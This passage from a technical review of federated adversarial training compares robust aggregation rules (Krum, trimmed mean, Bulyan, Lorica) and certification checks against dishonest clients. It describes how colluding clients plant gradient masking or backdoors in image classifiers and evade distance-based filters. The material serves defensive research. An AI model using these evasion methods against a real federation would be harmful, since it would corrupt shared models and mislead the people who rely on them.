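where 𝒩(m) contains the M − f − 2 updates closest to u_m. The server then applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Leaving out the most distant updates is essential. If the score covered all of them, two colluding clients could beat it, because one could shift the centre of the group towards the other. Krum requires M > 2f + 2. In the example, each score covers four neighbours, and the server picks client 3.

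The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. For parameter k, the server sorts the clients' values, drops the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{M-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{M-b} u_{(i),k}$$

Here u₍ᵢ₎,ₖ is the i-th smallest value. Yin and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses, the error of this rule shrinks roughly like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_m}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\Big)$$

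where α is the dishonest share of clients and each client holds n_m examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better. With 100 clients, 10 of them dishonest, the two terms in the brackets are equal, so the dishonest clients roughly double the error. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

Bulyan combines the two ideas. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), which introduced it, identifies a weakness of rules based on total distance. Suppose that honest updates to a model with a million parameters typically differ by 0.001 in each parameter. The distance between two of them is then about 1. An update can be wrong by 1 in a single parameter, a thousand times the usual difference, and still be about as close to an honest update as the other honest ones are. Bulyan therefore works in two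 steps:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has selected M − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it averages the M − 4f selected values closest to their median.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f dishonest ones, so it needs seven to tolerate one. The table below shows the results for the example, using a simplified first step for Bulyan that keeps the five updates with the lowest scores.

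| Rule | Aggregated gradient |
|---|---|
| Mean of the six honest clients | (−0.083, 0.040) |
| Plain average of all seven | (0.057, −0.037) |
| Krum | (−0.080, 0.040) |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | (−0.078, 0.036) |
| Bulyan (simplified) | (−0.090, 0.043) |

All three rules come close to the honest mean. In these forms they also give every client the same weight, so a client cannot gain influence by overstating how much data it has. But when honest clients hold different amounts of data, the result no longer estimates the gradient on the pooled data.

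### Honest updates that look dishonest

Robust rules work best when honest updates are close together, and adversarial training tends to spread them out, especially on skewed data. Krum's guarantee shows how demanding this requirement can be. Let g be the true gradient and S the typical distance of an honest gradient from it. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires S to be smaller than ‖g‖/η, where

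$$\eta = \sqrt{2\Big(M-f+\frac{f(M-f-2)+f^2(M-f-1)}{M-2f-2}\Big)}$$

With 51 clients and f = 5, η is about 13, so the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient must be less than a thirteenth of the true gradient's length. With f = 24, the most that Krum allows, η is about 177. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work when it fails. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) improved the best-known bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several low-scoring updates, is robust.

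Clients can reduce S by using larger batches, because averaging over four times as many examples halves the random part of the distance. This takes much more computation in FAT, where clients must attack the extra examples too. Larger batches don't reduce differences that come from the clients' data.

A filter is therefore likely to remove honest clients with unusual data, such as the only one with images of a rare class. *Lorica* tests this with 15 clients, one of which trained on wrong labels. After ten epochs of local adversarial training, the dishonest client's parameters overlapped with those of some honest clients whose data differed from the rest. Dropping every client that had drifted still gave higher clean and robust accuracy than averaging all the clients, but it discarded what the honest ones among them had learned.

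The problem could be worse when only some clients train adversarially. If 20% of clients run PGD and their updates differ consistently from the others, a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 20% of values could remove much of the federation's robustness along with the outliers. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

Secure aggregation creates a second conflict because it hides the updates from the filters. Krum is the easiest of the three rules to combine with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the distances between updates to choose one. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes a secure aggregation scheme designed to resist dishonest clients, with Krum as its example rule. The trimmed mean is harder to combine with secure aggregation because it requires comparing the clients' values for every parameter.

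### Testing the three rules in FAT

Zizzo and colleagues tested all three rules in the federation of 51 equal clients that they had used for plain FAT. They set the number of dishonest clients to the most each rule can tolerate, which is 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the dishonest clients tried to stop the model from learning by sending updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Against Krum, they tried to cause gradient masking.

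| Rule and dishonest clients | MNIST, clean / robust (%) | Fashion-MNIST, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, none | 99.09 / 90.92 | 88.67 / 69.41 |
| Trimmed mean, none | 99.03 / 92.82 | 85.07 / 69.07 |
| Trimmed mean, 24 | 93.98 / 46.20 | 70.02 / 50.54 |
| Bulyan, none | 99.06 / 92.71 | 88.94 / 69.97 |
| Bulyan, 12 | 96.57 / 79.01 | 78.09 / 60.09 |
| Krum, none | 97.41 / 81.82 | 85.49 / 70.02 |
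| Krum, 24, standard PGD | 88.42 / 81.99 | 77.33 / 67.41 |
| Krum, 24, PGD on rescaled outputs | 88.42 / 0.29 | 77.33 / 4.19 |

Without dishonest clients, the trimmed mean and Bulyan did about as well as plain averaging, except that the trimmed mean lost a little clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. This is surprising because both rules were set for the maximum number of dishonest clients, so they averaged only three clients' values for each parameter. However, the clients' data was IID, so their updates probably differed mostly by chance, and the test provides little evidence of how the rules would perform when honest clients have skewed data. Krum lost 9 points of robust accuracy on MNIST, probably because each round depended on one client's batch of 64 images.

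Clean accuracy was a poor measure of the damage done by dishonest clients. On MNIST, the model trained with the trimmed mean lost 5 points of clean accuracy but almost 47 points of robust accuracy. Its remaining robust accuracy, 46.20%, was measured at the best round and dropped quickly afterwards.

Krum's result is more worrying because the planted masking also made standard PGD accuracy misleading. On MNIST, PGD accuracy was almost the same with 24 dishonest clients as with none. The only warning in the standard scores was a 9-point drop in clean accuracy. A federation should therefore track clean and PGD accuracy, and also regularly run AutoAttack or a transfer attack.

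Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection and advise against Krum for FAT. The case against Krum is strong, but the comparison between Bulyan and the trimmed mean is not quite fair, because Bulyan faced half as many dishonest clients. The experiments also did not test plain averaging with dishonest clients, so the table does not show how much any rule helped. The planted masking failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan because averaging values around the median destroys the precise changes it depends on.

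A federation with 24 dishonest clients out of 51 is an extreme case. Xiong and colleagues argue that in realistic large federations, such attacks are weaker than claimed, even when the server has no defence. A small federation of organisations is more exposed, because a single compromised member is a noticeable share of its clients.

### Rounds with too many dishonest clients

The limits on f apply to the clients in each round, and a small sample can exceed them by chance. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them dishonest, with five chosen at random per round. The server took the median of the updates, which fails if at least three of the five are dishonest, as would happen in about 23% of rounds. Even with 25 dishonest clients, it would happen in about one round in 1,000, or two to three times in a run of 2,500 rounds.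 Krum and Bulyan cannot tolerate any dishonest clients in rounds of three, as in the FE-MNIST experiment.

The defence adds a check on the new model after aggregation. The server calculates bounds on the model's outputs over every input within the budget, so it doesn't need to search for adversarial examples. If the correct label always has the highest score, the image is certified, meaning no attack within the budget can change the answer.

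In the worked example, the input (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 0.8, and a perturbation within the budget of 0.3 can lower it by up to 0.9. The margin can fall to −0.1, so the input is not certified. Multiplying the parameters by 100 prevented FGSM from finding this weakness, but the input still fails certification because the bounds show that the margin can then fall to −10.

The table compares an honestly trained MNIST model with two tampered ones, the first with masked gradients and the second with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The certified loss measures how far a wrong label's score could exceed the correct label's in the worst case.

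| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy, ε = 0.25 (%) | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.1 (%) | Certified loss, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 98.78 | 92.03 | 91.4 | 33 |
| Masked gradients | 97.23 | 95.22 | 0.0 | 44,000 |
| Backdoor | 98.81 | 94.10 | 0.0 | 202 |

Both tampered models scored higher under PGD than the honest one, but neither had any certified images at a budget of 0.1. At the full budget of 0.25, the bounds become too loose and certified accuracy was zero for all three models, so the server also has to compare the certified loss. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model was harder to spot because it kept 41% certified accuracy at a budget of 1/255, against 60% for the honest model, although its certified loss was about nine times higher.

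The server accepts a new model only if its clean, PGD and certified accuracy are each at least 90% of the previous round's and its certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round. Because the check applies to the combined model, it should also work with secure aggregation, although Zizzo and colleagues did not test this.

Certification can take a few seconds per image on complex data, so the server checked only 1,000 MNIST images and 100 from CIFAR-10. The server also needs its own labelled images, which some federations don't have. An attacker who knows exactly which images the server checks could try to build a model that passes certification on those images alone. Zizzo and colleagues could not produce a working model like this on CIFAR-10, and they report that the defence can preserve robustness even against such an attacker.

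### Combining adversarial training with robust aggregation

Recent methods try to remove dishonest updates without losing honest ones that merely look unusual. *Lorica* does this by comparing each client with similar clients. After local adversarial training, the server:

1. groups clients whose uploaded parameters are close together;
2. takes the median of each parameter within a group as the group's centre;
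3. measures the distance ψ_m of each client from its group's centre;
4. excludes a client from the shared average if

$$\psi_m > \operatorname{median}(\psi) + \kappa\,\operatorname{MAD}(\psi)$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical difference between a distance and the group's median distance, and κ sets how strict the filter is. For example, if five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, the median is 1.3 and the MAD is 0.2. With κ = 3 the limit is 1.9, so the server excludes only the last client. It gives more weight to remaining clients that have close neighbours and more data.

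Qi and colleagues tested Lorica with 15 clients, of which 5% to 15%, or only one or two, were dishonest. The dishonest clients either trained on wrong labels or sent manipulated updates. The researchers compared Lorica with Sylva, their earlier method, combined with either the median or the trimmed mean. Lorica had higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, and Sylva's results worsened as the dishonest share grew.

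Lorica's lead over Sylva may not come entirely from the filter, because Lorica was already slightly ahead without dishonest clients. Neither attack was designed to make a weak model look robust, the strategy that defeated Krum. With grouping, a few colluding clients could also form the majority of a small group and set its median. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive or colluding clients may evade the filter. Their convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the filtered update equals the honest one on average.

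*Efficient Adversarial Training for Federated Image Systems* (2025) uses a simpler combination of mixed-batch training on the clients and a trimmed mean on the server, which typically drops 5% to 10% of the values at each end. Dropping more gives stronger protection but discards more honest updates and can slow training. Each client also sets its own perturbation budget in proportion to the standard deviation of its pixel values, and weak devices can use fewer PGD steps. This adapts training to each client, but it probably also makes honest updates differ more, which makes dishonest ones harder to trim.

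Comparing clients' model predictions may separate honest from dishonest clients better than comparing their model parameters. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, describes a defence that flags clients whose output scores are outliers. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, it kept clean accuracy within about 1% of the accuracy reached without an attack. It flagged almost no honest clients on IID data and about 0.3% on non-IID data. If those rates hold for clients that train adversarially, the defence would discard few honest updates.

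*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes nearest-neighbour mixing, a preparatory step from general work on dishonest clients. This step replaces each update with the average of the M − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the seven-client example, all six honest updates become (−0.083, 0.040), and Krum then returns the honest mean exactly. If the clients are very different, the mixing would also average away the differences that make each one useful.

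*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes learning each client's weight along with the model, to account for skewed data. Neither approach was designed for adversarial training, so a federation using FAT should test them for gradient masking before relying on them.
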